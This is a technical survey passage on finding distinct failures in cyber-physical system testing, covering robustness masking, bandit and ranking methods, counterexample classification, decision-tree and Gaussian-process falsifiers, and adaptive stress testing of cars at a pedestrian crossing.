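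Researchers call this the scale problem, or masking, and it can affect any requirement that joins conditions with "and" or "or". In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) showed how strong the effect can be by changing only the units. One requirement was that the speed stay below 134 and the engine below 4,780 rpm. Breach found violations in 15 of 30 runs with the original units, in all 30 when the units made the speed values a hundred times smaller, and in none when they made them ten times larger. With the larger speed values, the rpm margin was usually smaller than the speed margin and so set the score. The search therefore targeted the rpm limit, which the car cannot break.

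This also shows why putting both quantities on the same scale is not enough. Breach always failed on the version that multiplies the speed by ten, even though this makes the two limits comparable, at 1,340 and 4,780. The search needs information about which condition it can break, and the relative size of the numbers does not indicate this.

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each of the two conditions is a machine, and playing it means trying to break that condition alone. The reward is the fraction by which its robustness value has fallen since the first attempt:

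$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{highest value so far}-\text{latest value}}{\text{highest value so far}}$$

Changing the units multiplies the reward's numerator and denominator by the same number, which leaves the reward unchanged. The algorithm mostly picks the condition with the higher average reward but sometimes tries the other. It found a violation of the speed and rpm requirement in 27 to 29 of 30 runs, whatever the units.

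An "or" is harder because the system has to break both conditions at the same moment. The algorithm therefore measures one condition only at moments when the system is already breaking the other. For the requirement that the speed be above 19.8 whenever the car is in third gear, multiplying the speed by ten reduced Breach's successes from 14 to 4, while the bandit algorithm's went from 28 to 29. This requirement has the same "if, then" form as an embedded exclusion. But the algorithm accepts only two conditions joined moment by moment, so it can't directly handle an exclusion that concerns the whole run or a growing list of excluded regions.

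Ranking can handle longer lists of conditions. In *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*, Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020) looked for inputs that meet several conditions at once. Their car had to reach third gear while staying at or below 2,400 rpm and a speed of 60. Taking the minimum of the three robustness values favoured full braking with no throttle, because missing third gear by two gears scores only −2. A moderate throttle that met the other two conditions but exceeded the rpm limit by 9 scored worse, at −9.

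Sato and colleagues instead ranked the candidates in each generation separately on each condition and on the number of conditions they broke, then added up the ranks. This put the moderate throttle first. On this problem the ranking method succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 4 for Breach and 7 for Breach with a different implementation of the same optimiser. With a limit of 2,300 rpm, the ranking method succeeded in 9 runs and neither version of Breach succeeded in any. The ranking method's results depend on which condition it treats as the main objective. With the worst choice, its successes fell from 19 to 6 on the first problem and from 9 to 0 with the 2,300 rpm limit.

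A search for a new failure has the same structure as the problem Sato and colleagues studied, although they were not looking for failures. The input has to break the requirement and lie outside every known failure region. Ranking would let a tester describe one region by throttle and another by engine speed without deciding how many rpm should count as one unit of throttle. Their experiments did not test whether ranking helps exclude known regions.

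Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, solved the problem by hand for another transmission requirement. If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm throughout, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. With $m$ for the highest engine speed in the run and $s$ for the highest speed in those four seconds, their score is

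$$\rho = \begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(35-s)/35 & \text{if } m<3000\\[2pt] m/3000-\tfrac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A run that meets the rpm condition scores at most 0.5, and any other run scores at least 0.5, which is the same strict priority as in the lexicographic method. A tester could also score an excluded region this way, but someone has to choose the scales for each new condition.

They also tested a more automatic approach on an artificial function with three outputs, only one of which could fall below zero and so break its requirement. A single neural network that learned to generate tests from the minimum of the three values found a failure in 16 of 50 runs. Training a separate generator for each requirement raised this to 39. A bandit-like rule that usually picked the most successful generator, and trained only that one, raised it to 46. With only 80 tests per run, keeping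 the three values separate made a large difference.

Gains were much smaller in a larger test on the transmission model. Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and Åkesson (2022), in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification*, used up to 70 requirements, 32 of which described unsafe behaviour to look for. To reduce masking, they divided each margin by its largest absolute value during the run and added up margins where the usual rules take only the smallest. Their algorithm concentrated on one requirement at a time but checked every simulation against all those still unbroken. In the hardest setting, it broke an average of 19.3 of the 32 safety requirements with 3,000 simulations, compared with 18.3 for a baseline that tried extreme inputs and then random ones.

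Both algorithms removed a requirement from the list as soon as they broke it, which is a very coarse form of exclusion. Each new failure they counted therefore broke a different requirement, and the tester did not have to define a region of the input space to exclude. But this method misses a second fault that breaks the same requirement, and one fault can still break several requirements and be counted more than once. Full throttle, for example, might break both a speed limit and an rpm limit.

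### Exact exclusion in model checking

All the penalties above steer a search but do not guarantee its outcome. Model checking, a form of formal verification, can give a guarantee if the system is available as a mathematical model. A solver examines all runs of the model, usually up to a maximum length, and either returns one that breaks the requirement (a counterexample) or establishes that there is none. Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021), in *Counterexample Classification*, used such a solver to exclude whole classes of counterexamples.

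In the introductory example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while Eve listens. Eve can read plain messages immediately, but she needs Alice and Bob's key to read encrypted ones. She obtains the key as soon as she sees any encrypted message. The requirement is that Eve never reads a secret message. The model has infinitely many counterexamples because Alice and Bob can exchange any number of harmless messages before Eve reads a secret one.

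The solver might first return a run in which Alice sends a harmless message and Bob then sends a secret one, both in plain text. The algorithm collects every fact about this run that can be stated with user-supplied predicates, such as "equals" and "earlier than", and joins these facts into a description. It then uses the solver to check whether any run can fit the description and still meet the requirement. If so, the predicates are too weak to describe the failure, and the algorithm stops with an error. Otherwise it removes every fact that the violation does not depend on, including who sent the message, which leaves the description "at some point someone sends a secret message in plain text".

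The algorithm now adds this class to the model as a prohibition and asks the solver for another counterexample. After $n$ classes, with descriptions $w_1$ to $w_n$, the prohibition is

$$\neg(w_1 \lor w_2 \lor \dots \lor w_n),$$

which means that a run may not fit any of them. The second answer might be a run in which Eve obtains the key and Alice later sends an encrypted secret. The same steps reduce it to "Eve has the key, and later someone sends an encrypted secret message". With both classes forbidden, the solver finds no further counterexample, so the two descriptions cover every failure. Finally, the algorithm removes any class that the others already cover. The proof that this procedure ends assumes a finite number of counterexamples, which a limit on the length of the runs ensures.

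Vick and colleagues also applied the method to the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to communicate privately over an insecure network. They counted 270,000 counterexamples before their program ran out of memory. The algorithm grouped all the counterexamples into two classes. This took about 11 minutes for runs of up to 100 steps in one version of the protocol.

However, one of these classes was "Alice sends a message, and later Eve knows the secret key". This describes a set of failures exactly but explains almost nothing about how Eve succeeded. When the user added a predicate for replay attacks, in which Eve resends an earlier message, the algorithm found a third class that described the attack. The two general classes already covered every run in the third, so if the solver had forbidden those two first, it would never have returned a replay attack as a new failure. An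 exact exclusion can therefore still be too broad, because the runs in a class are all guaranteed to fail but are not guaranteed to fail for the same reason.

A simulator cannot provide even that guarantee. The algorithm relies on checking that every run in a class breaks the requirement and that no failing run remains outside the classes, but each simulation tests only one input. If 1.5, 2 and 2.5 all fail in the toy system, a tester who can see only the results cannot rule out that 2.2 passes. Likewise, the 90 constrained runs in the last row of the table found no failures. The car may never break the requirement unless both pedals are pressed at once, or all three methods may have missed inputs that break it without pressing both.

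Extra knowledge about the system can restore part of the guarantee. Suppose the robustness value never changes by more than $L$ when the input moves by 1. Then if a simulated input has a value of $-d$, every input within $d/L$ of it must also fail. In the toy system $L$ is 1, so the result of −1 at $x=2$ is enough to safely exclude everything between 1 and 3. But a transmission changes gear abruptly, and a small change in the throttle can decide whether it does so, so a useful value of $L$ is hard to establish. Without one, the tester has to estimate the failure region from the tests, for example by learning its boundaries from passing and failing runs.

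## Learning where failures lie: decision trees on control benchmarks

A decision tree is one way to learn such boundaries. It predicts a number by passing an input through a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the first throttle value is above 80. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) used decision trees to find failures in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. The trees in its tool, FlexiFal, describe failing inputs with conditions that a tester could easily use to exclude them, although FlexiFal itself does not exclude known failures.

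### From simulations to boxes

FlexiFal first runs random simulations and records each run's input values and robustness value. A standard algorithm then splits the runs into two groups by a condition on one input value, choosing the condition that makes the robustness values within each group as similar as possible. It splits each group again in the same way. The final groups are the leaves of the decision tree, and a leaf's prediction is the average robustness value of its runs.

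Each condition limits one input value, so every leaf corresponds to a box in the input space. For example, the box for "first throttle value above 80" and "second throttle value above 65" contains every input that meets both conditions, whatever its other throttle and brake values are.

FlexiFal collects the leaves with a negative prediction or, if there are none, the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. It draws a set number of random inputs from the first leaf's box, simulates them and counts the failures. If the count has reached the tester's target, FlexiFal stops. Otherwise it adds the new runs to its data and moves to the next box. After the last box, it fits a new tree to all the data and starts again.

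Kundu and colleagues used the tree-fitting software's default settings, under which the tree keeps splitting until all the runs in a leaf have the same robustness value. Two runs rarely have exactly the same value, so most leaves contain a single run. A failing box is then the space around one failing run, extending halfway to a neighbouring run wherever the tree has made a split.

Suppose the training data for the toy system are 21 evenly spaced runs, at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on. Four of them fail, at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 8. The tree therefore has four failing boxes: 1.25 to 1.75, 1.75 to 2.25, 2.25 to 2.75, and 7.75 to 8.25. The last one matches region B exactly, which is a coincidence of the spacing. The other three all lie in region A, so there are more failing boxes than failure regions. In this example, merging boxes that touch gives one box for each region.

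Boxes fit some failure regions badly. Suppose a run fails whenever two throttle values, each between 0 and 100, add up to more than 150. The failing inputs form a triangle, and the largest box inside it covers only half of the triangle's area. If the failure depends in the same way on the sum of seven throttle values, the largest box covers about 0.6% of the failure region. The tree then needs a great many boxes to describe one simple failure.

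### One failure or fifty

In the F-16 benchmark, a simulated aircraft has to avoid hitting the ground, and the input is its initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. FlexiFal found one failure with 400 simulations in 513 seconds. With a target of 50 failures, it needed 500 simulations and 650 seconds, only 100 more simulations than for one. The difference was also small on most other benchmarks. Generating the training data takes most of the time. In ten F-16 runs with a target of one failure, FlexiFal spent an average of 470 seconds generating data, 0.2 seconds fitting the tree and 67 seconds sampling from boxes.

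About half of the extra simulations failed, so the tree had found a part of the input space that is dense with failures. But the 50 failures may not have been different from each other. Kundu and colleagues give only the total, not the number from each box, and their algorithm could take all 50 from one box. In the toy system, every input in each of the four boxes fails, so if the program draws 50 inputs from the first box and the target is 50 failures, it stops there and never samples from the other three.

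A tester could prevent this by merging touching boxes and limiting the number of failures taken from each merged box. The boxes could also serve as exclusion regions, for instance as conditions in the penalty methods used on the transmission model. In the toy system, excluding the merged boxes would leave two strips of A uncovered, from 1 to 1.25 and from 2.75 to 3. A ball that is slightly too small leaves similar strips.

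*Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a coverage measure that could show whether a set of failures is spread out. It splits the input space into equal cells and divides the logarithm of the number of occupied cells by the logarithm of the total number. Halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 cells. Fifty failures would then score 0 if they were all in one cell and 0.5 if they were spread over 32.

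Limiting the number of failures per box does not help if the training data miss a region entirely. With 20 random runs of the toy system, there is about a 36% chance that none lands in B. The tree would still almost certainly have a failing leaf in A. Since the program uses passing leaves only when no leaf fails, it would then ignore near misses around B. Fitting a new tree is unlikely to help, because all the new data come from the boxes already chosen. FlexiFal can produce many failures with little computation from the regions its first simulations hit, but it has no way to search for others.

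### Results beside other tools

The tree procedure found inputs that violate 33 of the 37 requirements, nearly always in all ten runs. One of the four exceptions was the requirement that the car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, although a second table by Kundu and colleagues lists ten successes for FlexiFal on it. The table below compares the average number of simulations before the first failure with results from the 2024 competition. FReaK, one of the competing tools, fits a linear model to the system and uses it to calculate which input comes closest to failing.

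| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | FlexiFal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds | 18.8 | 2.2 | 51 |
| Last two of five cars stay within 40 of each other for 100 seconds | 16.4 | 3 | 169.9 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 472.2 | 17.4 | 314.2 |
| F-16 stays above the ground for 15 seconds | none found | none found | 371.7 |
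| Fuel mixture stays close to its target at high throttle | none found | none found | 21 |

FlexiFal is slower than random sampling on easy requirements because it has to generate training data first. It does better on harder requirements, where random sampling rarely or never finds a failure.

However, a better search does not easily explain the last row. A tree fitted to about 20 runs has at most about 20 leaves, so the average box fills at least about a twentieth of the input space. If inputs from such boxes fail almost immediately, random sampling should also have found a failure within its limit of 1,500 simulations. The tools may have run this model with different settings. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists 170 simulations for FlexiFal on the same requirement, while another tool violated it with its first simulation in all ten runs. Four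 entries also violated the F-16 requirement in every run that year, so that requirement no longer sets FlexiFal apart.

### Excluding a false alarm

FlexiFal's other procedure trains a neural network on recorded runs to predict the system's state at any given time. The network serves as a surrogate, and existing tools for finding errors in neural networks search it for an input that leads to an unsafe state. Since the network is only an approximation, FlexiFal then runs that input on the real system. If the real run is safe, the counterexample is spurious, or in other words a false alarm. FlexiFal removes it from the allowed inputs and searches the network again:

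$$I' = I \setminus \psi$$

$I$ is the original set of allowed inputs, and $\psi$ is the set of false alarms so far. On one oscillator benchmark, the neural procedure needed up to nine rounds to find a real failure, and only six of ten runs found one. It found violations of only 14 of the 37 requirements, partly because it can handle only requirements to stay out of a fixed set of unsafe states. Training the F-16 network took 1.4 hours, and the procedure still found no failure.

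Excluding a false alarm resembles excluding a known failure but has a different purpose. The real system passes on the false alarm's input, so the error is in the surrogate and excluding the input loses nothing. The tester excludes a true failure, which reveals an error in the system, only because it is already known.

Inputs near a true failure probably fail in the same way, so the tester wants to exclude the whole region around it, but the region around a false alarm may include real failures that the surrogate has slightly misplaced. Suppose a surrogate of the toy system puts the left edge of A at 0.8 instead of 1, and the search returns 0.9. Excluding everything within 0.5 of this false alarm would also remove the real failures between 1 and 1.4.

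Excluding only the exact input, as the formula does, avoids this but achieves little, because the search may next return 0.901. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, also excludes single inputs by keeping a list of those already tried. But its search moves on a grid, so the next candidate is always at least one grid step away.

Retraining the surrogate on a false alarm is usually better than excluding it, because retraining also corrects the predictions for neighbouring inputs. The tester can then drop the exclusion. FlexiFal's tree procedure retrains in this way whenever it adds new runs to its data. Retraining on a true failure strengthens the surrogate's prediction that the region fails, so the search returns there. A known failure therefore has to stay excluded until someone repairs the system.

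### Boxes labelled failing, safe or undecided

A tree gives every box a prediction, even if the box contains only one run. Part-X, a method that Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, developed, leaves a box undecided until it has enough evidence. In each box it fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives both a predicted robustness value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$, which is larger far from tested inputs. With the usual 95% level, the rule is roughly

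$$\begin{aligned}\text{failing:}&\quad \max_x\,[\mu(x)+1.96\,s(x)]<0\\ \text{safe:}&\quad \min_x\,[\mu(x)-1.96\,s(x)]>0\end{aligned}$$

A box that meets neither condition is undecided. Part-X cuts it in half along a randomly chosen input, runs more tests in each half and applies the rule again, until the boxes reach a minimum size or the simulations run out. It also keeps testing labeled boxes, especially those where the model predicts a higher probability of failure, and removes a label if new results contradict it.

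Part-X spends most of its tests along the edges of failure regions, where boxes tend to remain undecided. Pedrielli and colleagues tried it on a function of two inputs whose failing inputs form three separate regions. These regions cover about 17% of the input space, but the failing and undecided boxes together covered 25% to 32%. A tester who excluded both kinds of box would also exclude many passing inputs, and perhaps a small failure region that no test had hit. Excluding only the boxes labelled as failing is safer, but it leaves a thin rim of known failures around each region.

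For the F-16, Part-X also gave a good estimate of how common failures are. When the aircraft started at 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of inputs fail, compared with 0.0679% in 250,000 random simulations. At 2,338.4 feet, failures were so rare that the same number of random simulations found none, while 4 of 50 Part-X runs found at least one.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For one box with $n$ tests, it states that with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

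$$\text{mislabelled share of the box} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\alpha)+2\ln n+1}{n},$$

where $p$ is a probability that comes from the model. The bound is lowest when $p=1$. Even then, 20 tests at 95% confidence allow half the box to be mislabelled, and 100 tests allow 13%. The guarantee for the whole input space multiplies together one factor for each box, so it weakens as the number of boxes grows. It also assumes that the system is deterministic and that the tester knows the correct settings of the Gaussian process in advance.

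The competition results suggest that these problems matter in practice. One requirement for the automatic transmission is that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Part-X found a violation in all ten runs, yet its 95% confidence interval for the failing share ran from 0 to 0. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which implies a share of about 1.3%. Khandait and colleagues report these intervals without analysing them. A likely reason for the error is that 2,000 simulations are too few for so many inputs, which would leave most boxes with few tests. Whatever the cause, the tester should treat a "safe" label only as a reason to search elsewhere first.

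### Skipping behaviour that has already appeared

FlexiFal and Part-X look for failures without checking whether the system behaved differently each time. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, instead search for as many different behaviours as possible. Their method needs a simulator that reports the system's discrete mode, such as the gear a car is in. Two runs count as the same behaviour if they pass through the same sequence of modes. The tester does not have to write a requirement, but an engineer has to review the rare sequences by hand, because rare behaviour is not necessarily faulty.

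To avoid repeats, Wehbe and Bak assume that the inputs producing a given sequence form a convex set. If several tested inputs gave the same sequence, every input in their convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them, should give it too, so the program doesn't simulate those inputs. Unlike a box, a hull can follow a diagonal edge, and it grows as more tests produce the same sequence.

In the toy system, if the only behaviours are "pass" and "fail", the hull of passing tests at 0.5 and 9 contains all of A and B, so the program would skip every failure. Wehbe and Bak acknowledge that real systems are unlikely to meet the assumption strictly, and suggest occasionally testing inside the hulls as a safeguard. Longer mode sequences reduce the risk because they divide the inputs more finely.

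For the automatic transmission, a list of pass-or-fail results for 13 requirements replaced the mode sequence. This makes the method similar to a search for distinct failures, although it too misses a second fault that breaks the same requirements as the first. The search found 17 different lists using an average of 232 simulations, compared with 531 for random sampling.

This result came from the stronger of their two methods, which picks an input as far as possible from all the hulls. The simpler one picks inputs at random and rejects those inside a hull. In 16 benchmarks, an object moves through a grid, and its behaviour is defined by the sequence of cells it visits. On these, random sampling needed on average 6.24 times as many simulations as the distance method to find the same number of behaviours. For the rejection method, the factor was 2.63. On a model of a gearbox, the distance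 method found 30 behaviours about eight times as fast as random sampling.

The gap was widest on an artificial system with 100 convex regions, a few large and many small, which is an ideal case for the method. With two inputs, rejection was 16 times as fast as random sampling, but with ten it was slightly slower, because hardly any candidates fell inside a hull. Enclosing even a ten-dimensional cube takes 1,024 tests, one at each corner. With ten inputs, the distance method was still 369 times as fast as random sampling, because it moves away from earlier tests even when their hulls cover almost none of the input space.

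## Rewarding distance from earlier failures: cars at a pedestrian crossing

Wehbe and Bak's distance method picks each new test to be far from the earlier ones. A tester can also keep an ordinary search and add a reward for each failure that differs from those already found. This rules out no tests, so the tester does not have to decide where a failure region ends. But the search can still return known failures if the reward is too small or uses the wrong measure of difference.

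In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) added such a bonus to adaptive stress testing, a method that tends to find the same failure repeatedly. They tried it on simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any car will crash if the traffic around it behaves badly enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most probable failure. The search controls disturbances, such as the movements of pedestrians or the errors of a sensor, and a probability model gives the likelihood $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ of each disturbance $x_t$ when the simulation is in state $s_t$. The aim is

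$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\dots}\ \prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, chooses the disturbances. Its reward at each step is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

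$R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, and $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the most probable failing run has the highest total reward.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They had the software only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the failure.

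The repetition occurs because every failure earns the same reward, $R_E$. After finding one, the learner can improve its score only by making the run more probable, so a search that works perfectly ends at a single failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that this result is useful because no other failure can be more probable. They also warn that the search can get stuck at a local optimum, in which case a more probable failure may exist.

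### Twenty-five versions of one failure

In the experiment by Corso and colleagues, two cars drive one behind the other towards a crossing, and two pedestrians step out from opposite sides. The lead car starts 20 metres away at 11.1 metres per second, and the other starts 17 metres behind it at 12.5 metres per second. At each step, the search chooses six numbers per pedestrian, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for the errors in the measured position and velocity. A run fails if the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the two cars come within half a metre of each other, so some failures are near misses.

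The reward for a failure is 0. A run that reaches the time limit without a failure loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. At every other step, the reward is minus the Mahalanobis distance of the chosen disturbance. This distance measures how unusual the disturbance is compared with the normal spread, and is a proxy for the log probability.

The learner was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. It favors branches with high average rewards, adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and completes each run with random disturbances. The bonus doesn't depend on the outcome, so two rarely tried branches can both receive it even if they lead to the same kind of crash.

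Corso and colleagues searched for 25 failures, and all of them were of one type. In each, the lead car stops well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walks up to the stopped car. No change to the car's braking would prevent this.

To measure how different two failures are, they cut each path into $n$ consecutive segments, take the centre $c^i$ of each segment and average the distances between matching centres:

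$$D(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert c_1^i-c_2^i\rVert$$

They call this trajectory dissimilarity. A failure now earns a bonus instead of 0, while the rest of the reward stays the same:

$$R_{\text{failure}}=\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D(\tau,\tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_1$ to $\tau_m$ are the highest-scoring failures so far, up to the number the tester asked for, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. With the same number of search iterations, the results changed as follows.

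| Type of failure | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

Unlike any of the original 25 failures, the ten new ones point to possible faults in the cars' driving. However, 15 of the results are still of the old type, and the table has only one set of failures for each reward, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

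The distance also ignores some differences that matter. If a car covers the same stretch of road at a steady 5 metres per second in one run and a steady 10 in another, the centres of its segments are almost the same, so the distance between the runs is close to zero, even though speed may have caused only one of the crashes. To remove duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues instead compare relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before a collision. This comparison includes speed but omits the earlier part of the run, where the mistake may have happened.

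Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) developed the idea further in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*. They again used tree search at a crossing and found more diverse failures than the original method. Other researchers have since tried to learn the whole range of failures directly, and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) compares one such model with adaptive stress testing.

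### Average distance can favour a copy

The bonus depends on the average distance to earlier failures, so a repeated failure can earn a larger bonus than a new one. Suppose failures are points on a line and the search has already found two at 0 and one at 10. An exact copy of the failure at 10 has distances of 10, 10 and 0, which average 6.67. A new failure at 5 is 5 away from all three, so its average is 5 and it earns a smaller bonus than the copy.

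The minimum distance (to the nearest earlier failure) ranks them correctly because it is 0 for the copy and 5 for the new failure.

The average mainly rewards distance from the largest group, which in the crossing experiment is the 15 failures in which a pedestrian approaches the car. Suppose that failures of the same type are 0 apart and failures of different types are 1 apart. Another copy of the lead car's braking failure, which the search has already found four times, would have an average distance of 21/25, or 0.84. A completely new type that was 0.8 away from every earlier failure would have a lower average. Part of the variety in the table could therefore come from the search finding its rarer types of failure again.

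Novelty search, an older evolutionary method, compromises by replacing the usual objective with the average distance to the few nearest neighbours among earlier and current candidates, as *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) explains. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) uses the same kind of score to generate tests for games. In the example on the line, using one neighbour is equivalent to using the minimum distance and ranks the copy and the new failure correctly. With two neighbours they tie at 5, and with three the copy scores higher again. The number of neighbours should therefore be smaller than the number of copies already in a typical group, and the minimum is the safest choice while most groups have only one member.

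Tree search adds another difficulty because it stores average rewards. If a branch earned a large bonus for a new type of crash, that bonus still raises the branch's average after the crash is no longer new, so the search may return to that branch for a while.

### How much the bonus should count

The simplest way to combine a bonus with a robustness value is to subtract one from the other on every run. In the toy system, with the known failure at $x=2$, the search would minimise

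$$J(x)=\rho(x)-k\,|x-2|.$$

The score is −1 at $x=2$ and $-0.25-6k$ at $x=8$, the centre of the narrow failure region B. If $k$ is below 0.125, the bonus is too small and the search returns to the known failure at $x=2$. If $k$ is above 1, the bonus grows faster than the robustness value as $x$ moves right from 8. The lowest score is then at $x=10$, where the system passes with a robustness value of 1.75. The search therefore finds B only when $k$ is between 0.125 and 1.

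A tester cannot work out this range beforehand, because it depends on the units of the robustness value and on how deep and how far away the undiscovered failure is.

Paying the bonus only after a failure removes the upper limit:

$$J(x)=\begin{cases}-k\,|x-2| & \text{if } \rho(x)<0\\ \rho(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A passing input can no longer score below zero, however far away it is. Failures in the wide region A, which contains the known failure, score no lower than $-k$, while those in B reach almost $-6.25k$, so the lowest score is in B for any positive $k$. There is no longer a lower limit on $k$ either, because this score ignores the depth of a failure. As a result, the lowest scores are at inputs just below 8.25, at the far edge of B, where the system barely fails. Adding $\rho(x)$ to the first line would favour deeper failures when $k$ is below 1, but $k$ would then have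 to exceed 0.125 again.

The reward of Corso and colleagues also gives the bonus only for failures. Since a run without a failure loses at least 10,000 points, even an exact copy of a known failure normally scores higher than a safe run. However, $\gamma$ must be large enough for the bonus to outweigh the penalty for unlikely disturbances. Suppose a copy of the known failure loses 20 points, while a failure of a new type loses 50 and is on average 3 metres away from the earlier ones. If all the earlier failures are copies of each other, the new type scores higher only when $\gamma$ is above 10. A very large $\gamma$ would make the search accept far-fetched pedestrian behaviour and sensor errors to gain distance, which defeats the original aim of finding probable failures. Corso and colleagues do not state the value they used.

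A bonus given only after a run fails cannot guide the search towards a failure. In the toy system, a simple downhill search that starts at 4 still ends in A. The search needs some other way to explore, such as the random runs in tree search. The later survey by Corso and colleagues describes the same choice for the probability of a failure. A cost function can include the probability only when a run fails, or include it in every run with a chosen weight. The second option may be easier to optimise.

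### Leaving out failures that were not the car's fault

A failure can be far from earlier ones without being useful. A pedestrian could walk into a stopped car from the left, from the right or from behind, and each path would earn a distance bonus. Corso and colleagues therefore made a separate change that excludes failures unless the car behaved improperly beforehand.

They judge the car by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules designed so that no collisions would happen if everyone followed them. The rules calculate safe distances from speeds, reaction times and braking ability. When the gaps along and across the road are both too small, the car must respond properly, for example by braking hard enough. Let $f(\tau)$ be the share of time steps in run $\tau$ at which the car fails to do so. A run counts as a failure only if

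$$\tau\in E\quad\text{and}\quad f(\tau)>f_{\text{crit}},$$

where $E$ is the original set of failures and $f_{\text{crit}}$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The excluded failures form an exclusion region defined by behaviour. Unlike a list of known failures, it is complete before the search starts and does not grow.

Corso and colleagues used one car, one pedestrian and a different learning algorithm, and drew 1,000 disturbance sequences from the algorithm for each reward. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one example, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, every recorded collision involved some improper behaviour, and in most the car behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

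The formula for runs without a counted failure subtracts more points when the car has behaved more improperly. The sign is probably a misprint, because Corso and colleagues want to steer the search towards such behaviour.

The paper's example of a blameworthy collision also depends heavily on the rules for assigning blame. Sensor noise chosen by the search keeps the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it. Whether this is a fault in the car depends on how much noise its designers should have expected.

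Excluding failures by blame does not prevent repetition, since a search could return the same blameworthy collision 25 times. Combined with the distance bonus, this exclusion would probably have removed the 15 pedestrian failures from the table and made the search look for others. Corso and colleagues left that combination to future work. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, later guided the search with a classifier trained on situations that people had labelled as safe or dangerous. In one of two highway set-ups, the median share of improper behaviour rose from 21% to 32%. They used the driving rules to assess the failures afterwards, not to exclude any.

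Another way to assign blame is to ask whether a different driver would have avoided the collision. Lee and colleagues had already used this kind of comparison to look for encounters in which ACAS X fails and an older system does not. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, use a model of a careful and competent driver. They replay each collision with the other vehicle's path unchanged and let the model control the tested car's braking. They blame the tested car only if the model avoids the collision.

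Whether the tested car is judged to be at fault for a collision depends on the reference model. In one set of generated collisions in city traffic, the car was at fault in 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of cases under three different models, but in only 73.8% under all three. A tester who excluded collisions where the car was not at fault would thus discard between 3% and 20% of this set, depending on the model, or 26% if the car had to be at fault under all three. Under the main model, the car was at fault in just 7.3% and 44.8% of the collisions from two older generators, so most of those collisions would be discarded.

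Some of the discarded collisions could be real faults. The reference models can brake but not steer, so they may class a collision as unavoidable when a good driver could have avoided it by swerving. On roundabouts, where sideways movement matters more, the main model's share fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues tested only vehicles and note that pedestrians would need their own rules, so their method does not yet cover the pedestrian crossing.

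A tester can instead judge the behaviour of whoever provoked the collision. Humeniuk and colleagues give their adversarial car 30 points for a collision if it kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Otherwise they deduct points according to how far it cut into that distance. With the same budget, this adversary found more valid failures than an earlier one that earned the same reward for every collision. *ScenePilot* (2026) similarly looks for situations that the tested car cannot handle but that are physically possible to survive.

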